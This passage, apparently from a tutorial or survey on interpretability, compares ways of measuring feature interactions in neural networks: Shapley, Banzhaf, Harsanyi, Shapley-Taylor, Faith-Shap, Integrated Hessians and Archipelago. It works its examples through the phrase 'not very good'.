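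Suppose the output is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair then has a second difference of 1 when the other two features are both present and 0 otherwise, so its index is 1/3 by Shapley and 1/4 by Banzhaf. The gap widens quickly as the group grows. If ten features work only together, each pair has an index of 1/9 by Shapley but 1/256 by Banzhaf, according to the general formulas in Grabisch and Roubens.

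The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices can have opposite signs. In a model with four features, a pair's second difference might be 2 when the other two features are both absent or both present, and −3 when exactly one of them is present. The pair's Shapley index is then 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, while its Banzhaf index is (2 − 3 − 3 + 2)/4 = −1/2.

The Shapley and Banzhaf indices weight contexts very differently when the input is long. For a pair of words in a 100-word review, the Banzhaf index puts more than 99% of its weight on contexts of 34 to 64 words, because random masking rarely removes far more or far fewer than half of the other words. The Shapley index gives contexts of these sizes 31% of its weight. It gives the complete review a weight of 1/99, compared with 1/2⁹⁸ in the Banzhaf index.

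The axioms don't settle whether the Shapley or the Banzhaf index is better, because Grabisch and Roubens derive the Banzhaf index from the same four, with the Banzhaf value in place of the Shapley value. Zhang and colleagues, in their dropout paper, consider the Shapley index more standard because the Shapley value is the only value for single features that satisfies all the Shapley axioms. But the Shapley index for pairs doesn't satisfy one of those axioms, efficiency. A better argument for the Shapley index is that it gives more weight to contexts close to the input we want to explain. The Banzhaf index suits questions about half-masked inputs, such as how well a surrogate with interactions will predict the network's output under random masks.

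### What makes a pair strong?

Zhang and colleagues define the strength of an interaction as the absolute value of its index, so strong conflict counts as much as strong cooperation. In the example, "not" and "good" have the strongest interaction at 2.75, followed by "very" and "good" at 0.75 and "not" and "very" at 0.25.

A value of 2.75 is large in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 80% to about 20%, but it might be negligible on another scale. Because the index is linear, a network whose scores are ten times as large has indices ten times as large. A threshold chosen for one network may therefore make no sense for another, and it is safer to compare pairs within the same input. Zhang and colleagues did this for photographs of faces by mapping how strongly each patch interacts with its neighbours. Patches on the face usually interacted more strongly than patches in the background.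 The researchers rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1, so the maps show where interactions are relatively strong but not how strong they are.

Unless the input is small, a pair of features has too many contexts to test, so researchers estimate the index from a sample. The simplest method is to choose a context size at random, choose a random context of that size, and compute the second difference from four network outputs, then repeat this many times and average the results. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the second differences divided by the square root of the number of contexts sampled. If the standard deviation is 1 and researchers sample 100 contexts, the standard error is 0.1. Estimates of 0.75 and 0.70 would then be too close to rank. Halving the error would take four times as many contexts.

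Searching for the strongest pairs makes this worse. If all 4,950 pairs in a 100-word review had a true index of zero and normally distributed errors of this size, about 13 would get estimates beyond ±0.3. Pairs therefore rank at the top partly because of chance errors, so the top pairs are worth estimating again on new contexts.

Reusing each masked output for every feature and pair takes less computation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) derives bounds on the variance of such an estimator. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features for single features, but in proportion to the number of features for pairs. Going from 10 to 100 features roughly doubles the bound for single features and multiplies the bound for pairs by ten, so a sample large enough to rank words may be too small to rank pairs of words.

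Even an exact index can be misleading if a pair interacts differently in different contexts. Suppose the network gave "not very good" a score of −2 instead of −0.5, so that "very" intensified "not good" just as it intensifies "good". "Very" and "good" would then have a second difference of 1 without "not" and −1 with it. Their index would be 0, although they interact in both contexts.

A large average can also hide disagreement between contexts. An index of 2 could come from a second difference of 2 in every context, or from 5 in contexts with half of the total weight and −1 in the rest. In the second case, the pair would rank as strongly cooperative even if its second difference in the complete input were −1. Fujimoto and colleagues stress that the sign of an index describes an interaction only on average. If the second differences have the same sign in every context, as they do for "not"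 and "good", the index has that sign under any weighting. Otherwise, the standard deviation of the second differences, weighted like the index, is a useful warning. It is 0 when every second difference is 2, and 3 when they are split between 5 and −1.

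## How do other features change the interaction of a pair?

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's second differences over all contexts, so it doesn't show whether two words interact by themselves or only as part of a longer phrase. To find out, we can average over contexts of one size at a time, or separate the effect of the pair from the effects of larger groups that contain it.

### Interactions by context size

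Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders*, define I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) as the mean second difference of i and j over all contexts of exactly m other features. With n features in total, m runs from 0 to n − 2. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight, so it is the plain average of these n − 1 values:

I(i, j) = ( I⁽⁰⁾(i, j) + I⁽¹⁾(i, j) + … + I⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾(i, j) ) / (n − 1)

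In "not very good", each pair has one context of each size. For "not" and "good", I⁽⁰⁾ is −2.5 and I⁽¹⁾ is −3, and their average is the index, −2.75.

Longer inputs give a more informative profile. Suppose an input has 12 features, and the output is 1 when all the features in a certain group are present and 0 otherwise. The second difference of two features in the group is 1 if the context contains the rest of the group and 0 otherwise, so I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the share of contexts of size m that contain the rest of the group.

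| Size of the group | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 8 | m = 10 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/11 |

All four groups have the same value at m = 10, even though the rest of the input doesn't affect how the two features in the first row interact. A strong interaction in a large context therefore doesn't show that many features interact as a group, although Deng and colleagues describe it that way. The evidence for larger groups is a change in the value as m grows.

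Values in the middle of a profile are averages over far more contexts than values at the ends. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls the number of contexts at each size the contextual variability. As with the index itself, a value near zero can result from positive and negative second differences that cancel. This matters for the profiles measured in image networks, which are typically weakest in the middle.

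### Adding the pairs up to the output

The interactions by context size also account for the network's full output:

v(all features) = v(no features) + Σ ( v(only i) − v(no features) ) + Σ w⁽ᵐ⁾ I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j)

where w⁽ᵐ⁾ = (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)). The first sum runs over single features. The second runs over all context sizes and all ordered pairs, so it counts "not, good" and "good, not" separately.

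In the example, the single words contribute −0.5 + 0 + 2 = 1.5. The weights are 1/3 for m = 0 and 1/6 for m = 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 once we combine the two orderings of each pair. The second differences of the three pairs add up to −2.5 + 1 + 0 = −1.5 at m = 0 and −3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −3 at m = 1. Their weighted sum is (2/3)(−1.5) + (1/3)(−3) = −2. Adding this to 1.5 gives −0.5, the output for the full phrase.

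*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves this decomposition. One way to derive it starts with the average amount that feature i adds to contexts of size m. Adding a random feature j to the context changes this amount, on average, by the mean of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) over all the other features. For example, "not" adds −0.5 by itself and an average of −1.75 to one other word. The change of −1.25 is the average of its interactions at m = 0, which are −2.5 with "good" and 0 with "very".

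The Shapley value of i is the mean of its average contributions at the n context sizes from 0 to n − 1. An interaction at size m affects only the contributions at larger sizes, of which there are n − 1 − m. Its weight w⁽ᵐ⁾ is therefore (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)), where the n comes from averaging over context sizes and the n − 1 from averaging over the other features. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the full change in output.

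The weights fall as m grows because we count a feature's separate effect as its effect on a fully masked input, so the fall doesn't mean that networks rely less on interactions in large contexts. We could equally start from the effect of adding each word last, which is −3.5 for "not", 0.5 for "very" and 0 for "good". The same derivation then gives weights of −(m + 1) / (n(n − 1)), which grow in size with m. The single words now contribute −3 and the pairs 2.5, and the total is still −0.5.

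### The Harsanyi interaction

The Harsanyi interaction, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in a 1963 paper on bargaining, assigns an effect to each group of features instead of each pair. It is the effect that appears only when the whole group is present, after we subtract the effects of all its smaller subsets. The formula for a group S is

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a single feature, H is the change in output when only that feature is kept. For a pair, H is the second difference in the empty context. For three features, it combines eight outputs with alternating signs.

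| Group | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.5 − 0 | −0.5 |
| very | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| not, good | −1 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 | −2.5 |
| very, good | 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 | 1 |
| not, very | −0.5 − (−0.5) − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| not, very, good | −0.5 − (−1) − 3 − (−0.5) + (−0.5) + 0 + 2 − 0 | −0.5 |

The value for all three words is how much any one of them changes the second difference of the other two. For example, adding "very" changes the second difference of "not" and "good" from −2.5 to −3.

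In a larger context S, the second difference of i and j is the sum of H over all groups made up of i, j and any subset of S. Other features can therefore change a pair's interaction only through larger groups that contain the pair.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that if a function equals its Taylor series around the baseline, the Harsanyi interaction H(S) is the sum of the terms that contain every feature in S and no others. For example, take f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of 0. The first term equals 2 and contains only x₁, so H of the first feature is 2. The other two terms equal 6 and 12 and contain both features, so H of the pair is 18.

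### How the Shapley index combines groups

The Shapley interaction index of a pair is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of every group that contains the pair, each divided by one less than the group's size. For "not" and "good", this gives −2.5/1 + (−0.5)/2 = −2.75.

The divisor arises because the index averages over random orders that treat i and j as one item, so a group of g features becomes g − 1 items. The group's effect appears in the second difference only if the pair comes after all the other members. Each of the g − 1 items is equally likely to come last, so this happens with probability 1/(g − 1). Because the index is linear, the result extends to any combination of groups.

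This also explains why the indices of all pairs don't add up to the output. A group of g features contains g(g − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair receives 1/(g − 1) of the group's effect, so the total counts that effect g/2 times. The three-word interaction of −0.5 contributes −0.25 to each pair, or −0.75 in total. Adding the −1.5 from the Harsanyi interactions of the pairs gives the −2.25 found earlier. Shapley values count each group's effect only once because they split it equally among the group's members. For "not", this gives −0.5 − 2.5/2 − 0.5/3 = −1.92.

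### Two meanings of "order"

Many papers describe interactions by their "order", which can mean either context size or group size. Zhang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues use it for context size, so their tenth-order interaction is the average second difference of two features in contexts of ten others. Ren and colleagues use it for group size, so theirs is the Harsanyi interaction of a single group of ten features. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same averages as Deng and colleagues but includes the pair in the count, so Deng and colleagues' order m is order m + 2 in that paper.

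The first two meanings are related by a formula. Let J⁽ᵖ⁾(i, j) be the average Harsanyi interaction of the groups that consist of i, j and exactly p other features. A context of m features has C(m, p) subsets of size p, where C(m, p) is the number of ways to choose p things from m, so

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = J⁽⁰⁾(i, j) + C(m, 1) · J⁽¹⁾(i, j) + C(m, 2) · J⁽²⁾(i, j) + … + J⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j)

Zhang and colleagues proposed J⁽ᵖ⁾ as a "purified" measure because I⁽ᵐ⁾ mixes groups of every size from 2 to m + 2.

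The coefficients can make weak interactions look strong. Suppose two words in a 100-word review have a Harsanyi interaction of zero, but each of the other 98 words forms a three-way interaction of 0.01 with them. If there are no larger interactions, I⁽ᵐ⁾ is 0.01m, which reaches 0.98 in the complete review. The pair then has a strong interaction of order 98 in the first sense, although no interacting group has more than three words.

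A claim about "high-order interactions" may concern large contexts or large groups, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Order refers to context size if a paper's formula averages second differences of a pair, and to group size if the formula alternates signs over the subsets of a group.

### The matching property

Harsanyi interactions reproduce the network's output for every masked version of the input. To find v(S), take the output with everything masked and add the interactions of all groups that are fully present:

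v(S) = v(no features) + Σ H(T)

The sum runs over all nonempty subsets T of S. For "very good", it gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. For the full phrase, the single words contribute 1.5, the pairs −1.5 and the triple −0.5, for a total of −0.5.

To prove this, treat v(no features) as H of the empty set and replace every H(T) by its formula. The right-hand side becomes a sum of outputs v(L) for subsets L of S. Each v(L) appears once for every set T that contains L and lies within S, with sign (−1)^(|T| − |L|). If S has k more features than L, there are C(k, r) such sets with r more features than L. The total coefficient of v(L) is therefore

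C(k, 0) − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … ± C(k, k) = (1 − 1)ᵏ

This is 0 when k is at least 1. Only L = S remains, with a coefficient of 1, so the sum equals v(S).

Only one assignment of effects to groups satisfies this rule, because the outputs for single features determine their effects, the outputs for pairs then determine the pair effects, and so on up to the full input.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) gives the property for any function that assigns a number to each set of features, and the proof uses nothing specific to neural networks. If we chose the eight outputs for "not very good" by rolling dice, their Harsanyi interactions would still reproduce them exactly. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. The formula only rewrites 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ other numbers, and we can always convert them back, so no information is lost.

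Some papers overstate what the property shows. Qin and colleagues cite it as a theoretical guarantee for treating interactions as the inference patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. But the property is an identity that also holds for dice rolls, so it can't show how a model reaches its answers. Ren and colleagues also require two properties that do depend on the network: only a few interactions should be strong, and the strong ones should recur across inputs of the same category. Whether a few interactions are enough has to be tested empirically.

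Random functions satisfy the matching property but usually fail the first of these tests. If the outputs are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the Harsanyi interaction of ten features combines 1,024 of them and has a standard deviation of 32, compared with about 1.4 for a single feature. The interactions of a random function therefore tend to be strongest in the largest groups.

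Harsanyi interactions also shorten the test for additivity, because a game is additive exactly when they are zero for every group of two or more features (*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, 2026). For three words, the test checks four numbers instead of six second differences. If only single features and pairs have nonzero values, 5,050 numbers and an offset determine the model's output on all 2¹⁰⁰ masked versions of a 100-word review.

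### AND and OR interactions

A Harsanyi interaction behaves like a logical AND because its effect is added only when every feature in the group is present. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of "take it easy", which needs all three words to mean "calm down".

This form is awkward for redundant words. In their other example, a film is "boring and disappointing", and either word is enough to make the review negative. If either word alone changes the output from 0 to −1 and adding the other has no further effect, the Harsanyi interactions are −1 for each word and +1 for the pair. The positive value only corrects for double counting. A single OR interaction of −1, which applies when at least one of the words is present, describes the same outputs more simply.

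Li and Zhang define the OR interaction of a nonempty group S as

O(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(all features except T)

where T again runs over all subsets of S. The output for any masked input is v(no features) plus the OR interactions of all groups with at least one feature present. Qin and colleagues show that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the kept and masked states swapped and the sign reversed.

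For a pair, the AND interaction is the second difference with everything else masked, while the OR interaction is minus the second difference with everything else kept. For "not" and "good", these are −2.5 and 3. Both describe the same conflict, and either type alone can reproduce all eight outputs.

Researchers usually combine the two types to get a shorter explanation. They split each output into two parts,

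v_AND(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_OR(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S)

and compute AND interactions from the first and OR interactions from the second. The numbers γ(S), one for each masked input, are free. An optimiser chooses them to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, which favours explanations with few nonzero terms. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses this method too. The two parts add up to v(S) whatever γ is, so the matching property holds for every split.

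The network's outputs therefore don't determine which interactions are AND and which are OR. The choice comes from the preference for small totals, and even that may not settle it. Here are two splits for "not very good":

| Term | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| good | 2 | 0 |
| not AND good | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| not OR good | 0 | 2 |
| very AND good | 1 | 1 |
| not AND very AND good | −0.5 | −0.5 |
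| Sum of absolute values | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Both splits reproduce all eight outputs with five nonzero terms, and no other split has a smaller total. In the first, "good" has a positive effect of its own and "not" reverses it. In the second, "good" contributes positively only through an OR interaction with "not". The first is much closer to how people would explain the phrase, but the optimisation does not favour it because the two totals are equal.

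Li and Zhang also let the interactions match each of the network's outputs only approximately, which makes the explanation shorter still. They suggest limiting the error to 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full input and the fully masked one, which would be 0.025 in the example.

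## Why do different measurements of the same pair disagree?

Two researchers can measure the interaction between the same two words in the same network and get different numbers, sometimes with opposite signs, without either making a mistake. What they measure depends on the index they choose, the baseline value they use for masked features, and the scale they use for the output. It also depends on whether they compute interactions from masked inputs, derivatives or weights.

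### The index

If a network has no interactions among three or more features, a pair's second difference is the same in every context, so every way of averaging it gives the same result. Differences between the indices therefore come only from interactions among larger groups.

Suppose the output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Any two of them do nothing without the third, so the Harsanyi interaction of each pair is 0, and the whole effect belongs to the group of three. But an explanation limited to single features and pairs has to assign this effect to those instead.

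The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the Shapley interaction index, assigns values only to groups of features up to a chosen size. With a limit of two, each single feature gets the change in output from unmasking it alone in a fully masked input, and the pairs share the rest of the output change. A pair's value is its second difference averaged over all orders of the features, where the context in each order is the set of features that come before both i and j. In this example, the single features get 0 and each pair gets 1/3.

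*Faith-Shap* instead treats the explanation as a surrogate for the model. It fits a number to each single feature and each pair by weighted least squares, so that their sums approximate the outputs for masked inputs. The sums must match the outputs exactly when all features are present and when none are. In the example, let a be the number for each single feature and b the number for each pair, so 3a + 3b = 1. The surrogate predicts a when one feature is present and 2a + b when two are, and the true output is 0 in both cases. With three features, all the partly masked inputs have equal weight, so the method minimises a² + (2a + b)², which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

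A third option is to keep the Shapley interaction index for pairs and score each single feature by its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair indices. Researchers later extended this rule to larger groups and called the results n-Shapley values. In the example, each single feature gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same as in *Faith-Shap*, but the two methods differ for a group of four.

| Index | Pair in a group of three | Single feature | Pair in a group of four | Single feature |
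|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, limit two | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, limit two | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Shapley, with n-Shapley single values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | – | 1/4 | – |

The negative values are easy to misread, because no feature in these examples lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to them using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature adds 1 on its own. They give the adjusted single value as 1 − c/3, but their own definition yields 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. *Faith-Shap* assigns the same 1 − c/6, so the objection applies to it too, but it fits better than Shapley-Taylor. In the three-feature example, its squared errors over the masked inputs add up to 1/6, compared with 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

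All of these indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Adding efficiency determines a unique value for single features but not for pairs, so each index needs a further condition. The Shapley interaction index satisfies the recursive axiom but not efficiency. The same is true of the Banzhaf index, which also requires the value of two merged features to equal the sum of their separate values. Shapley-Taylor satisfies efficiency and the interaction distribution axiom, under which a group's joint effect never counts towards a smaller group unless the smaller one is at the size limit. *Faith-Shap* satisfies efficiency and also requires the best fit. Harsanyi interactions are efficient only if we list groups of every size.

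Published tables of these properties may contain errors. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) marks the Shapley interaction index as failing linearity, but the index is a weighted sum of model outputs and is therefore linear.

For pairs, we can also compare the indices by how much weight they give to each context size. These are the weights for two words in a 100-word review:

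| Index | No other words | 49 other words | All 98 other words | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 100% | 0 | 0 | The joint effect with everything else masked |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.02% | The pair's share of the output if each word keeps the effect it has alone |
| Shapley | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | How much one word's presence changes the other's Shapley value |
| Faith-Shap | 0.06% | 1.5% | 0.06% | The pair's coefficient in the best-fitting explanation that stops at pairs |
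| Banzhaf | about 0 | 8.0% | about 0 | The average joint effect when half the other words are masked at random |

The Shapley-Taylor weights decrease linearly as the context grows. Counted for both orderings of the pair, they are the weights that make pairs add up to the full output. The complete review gets a weight of 1/4,950, a fiftieth of its weight in the Shapley interaction index, so Shapley-Taylor is a poor choice for measuring how two words interact in the text as written.

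The weights a method gives to different contexts can change the sign of a pair's score. In an example from *Faith-Shap*, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair present reduces the total by 0.1. The second difference for a pair is 1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. The pair scores 0.1 by Shapley-Taylor, 0 by Shapley, −0.09 by Faith-Shap and −0.11 by Banzhaf. *Faith-Shap* considers −0.1 the sensible answer, and that is the second difference in most contexts, but the 1.9 with nobody else present is also a real interaction.

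Dhamdhere and colleagues give their own counterexample, a majority vote among three features that outputs 1 when at least two are present. For any pair, the second difference is 1 with the third feature masked and −1 with it kept. These average to 0, so the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, which they find unreasonable for a function that depends entirely on combinations. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0 and assigns 1/3 to each single feature, as if the vote were additive.

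### The baseline

For f = x₁x₂ with baseline values b₁ and b₂, the second difference is

x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

At the input (2, 3), the measured interaction is 6 with a baseline of (0, 0), 2 with (1, 1) and −3 with (3, 0). Each value is the joint effect of a different change in the inputs, so none of them is the true interaction.

When no single baseline is natural, researchers can average over many, such as baselines drawn from the training data. For the product x₁x₂, the average interaction is (x₁ − mean of b₁)(x₂ − mean of b₂) plus the covariance of b₁ and b₂. If both means are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the interaction at (2, 3) is 2.5. Correlations in the data therefore affect the result when both baseline values come from the same training example.

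*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) compared four baselines on simulated data with known interactions: the minimum of every feature, one random point, many random points and many training examples. Averaging over many random points or many training examples identified the strongest interactions better than using either single baseline, and training examples worked best. But the simulated features were independent, so any combination of ordinary values was plausible. The test therefore doesn't cover the main worry about masking, that masked inputs may look nothing like the data.

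Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and compare two functions:

f = x₁ + x₂ and g = x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)²

The functions f and g give the same output on every real input, but at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, the interaction is 0 for f and 2 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −10 for g. The difference comes entirely from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Real networks have the same problem, because at least three of the four outputs in a second difference are for masked inputs. A photograph with grey squares or a sentence full of padding may produce outputs that reflect the masking more than the features. Sarpong and Commey list such unnatural inputs and sensitivity to the baseline among the common ways attributions fail.

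Averaging over values that are plausible given the remaining features avoids this, because it uses only inputs on which f and g agree and so gives both the same interaction. But if the features average zero, that interaction is the −2 found earlier for f, which comes from the dependence between features in the data. This conditional average also requires a model of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to estimate for text and images. A fixed baseline is better for studying what the network computes, including on unusual inputs, while the conditional average is better for studying its behaviour on typical data.

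### The output scale

Suppose two features each add 1 to log-odds of 0. The log-odds are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the second difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, which give

0.881 − 0.731 − 0.731 + 0.5 = −0.081

Two features that contribute separately to the log-odds can still interact in probability, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens towards 1. If the log-odds start at −3 and each feature adds 1, the probability is 0.047 with neither feature, 0.119 with either one alone and 0.269 with both, so the interaction is +0.078. The same two contributions therefore look redundant when the network is already fairly confident in the class and complementary when the class is unlikely.

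Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. For example, "good" raises the output from 0 to 2 without "not", but lowers it from −0.5 to −1 with "not". Such a change of scale can't reverse the direction of either change, so the second difference of "not" and "good" remains negative. On the probability scale, it is −0.49.

Saturation can also occur inside the network. Janizek and colleagues gave a sentiment model a series of phrases from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The model's confidence that the phrase was negative rose only from 0.9981 to 0.9984, and the negative adjectives interacted positively with each other. In log-odds, it rose from about 6.26 to 6.44, so the three extra adjectives had little effect on either scale. Switching to log-odds would not have removed the interaction.

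Log-odds are usually better for studying how a network combines evidence, because converting them to probabilities creates additional interactions. Probability makes more sense when a decision depends on it, as with a rule that flags anything above 90%.

### Second derivatives along a path

Integrated Hessians, the method Janizek and colleagues introduced, uses derivatives instead of masked inputs. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to feature i along the way. Applying the same procedure to the result, this time for feature j, gives

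Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where α and β run from 0 to 1 and the second derivative is taken at the point b + αβ(x − b). The path matters because a network can be flat at the input itself. In a network trained on exclusive-or, second derivatives at the data points are zero, but the integral finds the negative interaction.

For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of 0, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ(1, 2) = 6/4 = 1.5. The second difference is 6. Γ(2, 1) is also 1.5, and the other 3 is assigned to the features' own effects, Γ(1, 1) and Γ(2, 2), although neither feature has an effect alone. The four terms add up to the output. A reader who compared the 1.5 directly with a Shapley interaction index would think the interaction was only a quarter as strong.

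Networks built from ReLU cause a further difficulty. They consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the creases, where they don't exist. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), moving both inputs from −1 to 1 gives a second difference of 2, but a direct calculation of Integrated Hessians would give 0. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU after training with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus:

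SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

Here β is a separate setting that controls how sharp the bend is. A larger β keeps the smoothed network closer to the original but requires more points along the path, because the curvature is in a narrower region. Smoothing makes the interaction detectable, but the measured value still differs from the second difference. In this example, Γ(1, 2) approaches only 0.35 even as β grows without limit.

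### Reading interactions from the weights

Neural Interaction Detection measures interactions from the network's weights alone, without any input. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) starts from the fact that features can interact only if they feed into a common unit inside the network. For each unit in the first layer, the method multiplies an average of the unit's weights for the features in question by a bound on how strongly the unit can affect the output. It then adds up these products across all the units. The average must be low if any one weight is low, and the minimum meets this requirement. For example, if a unit has weights of 3 and 0.5 for two features and a bound of 2 on its influence, its contribution using the minimum is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

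The result is one ranking for the whole network, so it can't show that a pair interacts in one sentence and not in another. The method also ignores the signs of the weights. Suppose two units each compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. The output is always 0, but the method reports a strength of 2. More generally, Janizek and colleagues object that two networks can compute the same function with different weights and get different interactions.

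### Archipelago

Archipelago, by Tsang and colleagues, uses masked inputs again but finds interactions and scores them in separate steps. The first step, ArchDetect, averages the squares of a pair's second differences in only two contexts, the complete input and the fully masked one. (The full formula also divides each second difference by the distances between the features' values and their baselines.) For "not" and "good", this gives (2.5² + 3²)/2 = 7.625. Squaring loses the sign but prevents cancellation, so a pair with second differences of 1 and −1 scores 1 instead of 0.

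ArchDetect's two contexts work well for large groups of interacting features. If 20 features have an effect only when all are present, each pair scores 1/2 by ArchDetect, 1/19 by the Shapley interaction index and 1/262,144 by the Banzhaf index. But ArchDetect misses pairs that interact only when some, but not all, of the other features are masked. Tsang and colleagues assume such cases are unlikely, because a blank token shouldn't have any special meaning in combination with real words.

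Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups and scores each group by its total effect when everything else is masked. These scores add up to the full change in output only if the groups don't interact. If we kept "not" and "good" as one group and "very" as another, the scores would be −1 and 0, but the phrase changes the output by −0.5. Janizek and colleagues prove that if the groups don't interact, a group's score is its Shapley value as a single player. They conclude that the score shouldn't be compared with interaction indices. The number of groups is another choice. *H-Sets* (2026), which finds groups of image features from second derivatives, fixed it at five for both methods in its comparison with Archipelago.

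### Tests on known interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data with ten independent features. The target was a weighted sum of 20 pair interactions, and a small network learned it almost perfectly. For each method, they took the interactions that the method ranked highest, replaced their contributions to the target with noise, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. A method that ranks the strongest interactions first should make the error grow fastest.

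Integrated Hessians beat ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection and second derivatives at the input on all five kinds of interaction tested, which included products, maxima and cosines of sums. It did about as well as the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices.

This is good evidence that Integrated Hessians ranks pairs sensibly despite its different scale. But the target contained no groups larger than two, so all the indices based on second differences agree on it, and the test can't show which index handles larger groups best. For the same reason, ArchDetect's choice of contexts probably didn't cause its poorer result. Without the division by distance, it would have ranked pairs by the size of their second differences, as the Shapley index does. Neural Interaction Detection was also at a disadvantage because it had to use one ranking for every example, while the other methods could adapt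 their rankings to each example. A harder test would include larger groups, such as the joint effects of 20 features in some of the functions Tsang and colleagues built for Archipelago.

### Interactions as explanations of attributions

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) derives interactions from whichever single-feature attribution a researcher already uses. It always keeps feature i and treats i's attribution as the output of a new game among the other features. The Shapley value of feature j in this game, called the meta-attribution from j to i, measures how much j contributes to i's attribution.

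In "not very good", the Shapley value of "good" is 1.08. It would be 2 if "good" were the only word, 0.75 with only "not" added, and 2.5 with only "very" added. Adding "not" therefore changes it by 0.75 − 2 = −1.25 if "very" is absent and by 1.08 − 2.5 = −1.42 if "very" is present. The average, −1.33, is the meta-attribution from "not" to "good". The same calculation gives 0.42 for "very", and adding both to 2 gives the original value, 2 − 1.33 + 0.42 = 1.08. The meta-attribution from "good" to "not" is also −1.33, so the two directions add up to −2.67, which is the Shapley-Taylor index of the pair. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two directions always add up to this index.

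Other attributions give other answers. The paper works through f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of 0. At the input (1, 3), the first feature contributes 1 alone and the joint term is 9:

| Method | Own effect of x₁ | Own effect of x₂ | From x₂ to x₁ | From x₁ to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution, Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
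| Meta-attribution, Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution, gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

Integrated Hessians counts 5 of the 9 units of joint effect as the features' own effects. The meta-attributions avoid this but still disagree because the attributions they explain disagree. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at the input, and the resulting attributions don't add up to the output.

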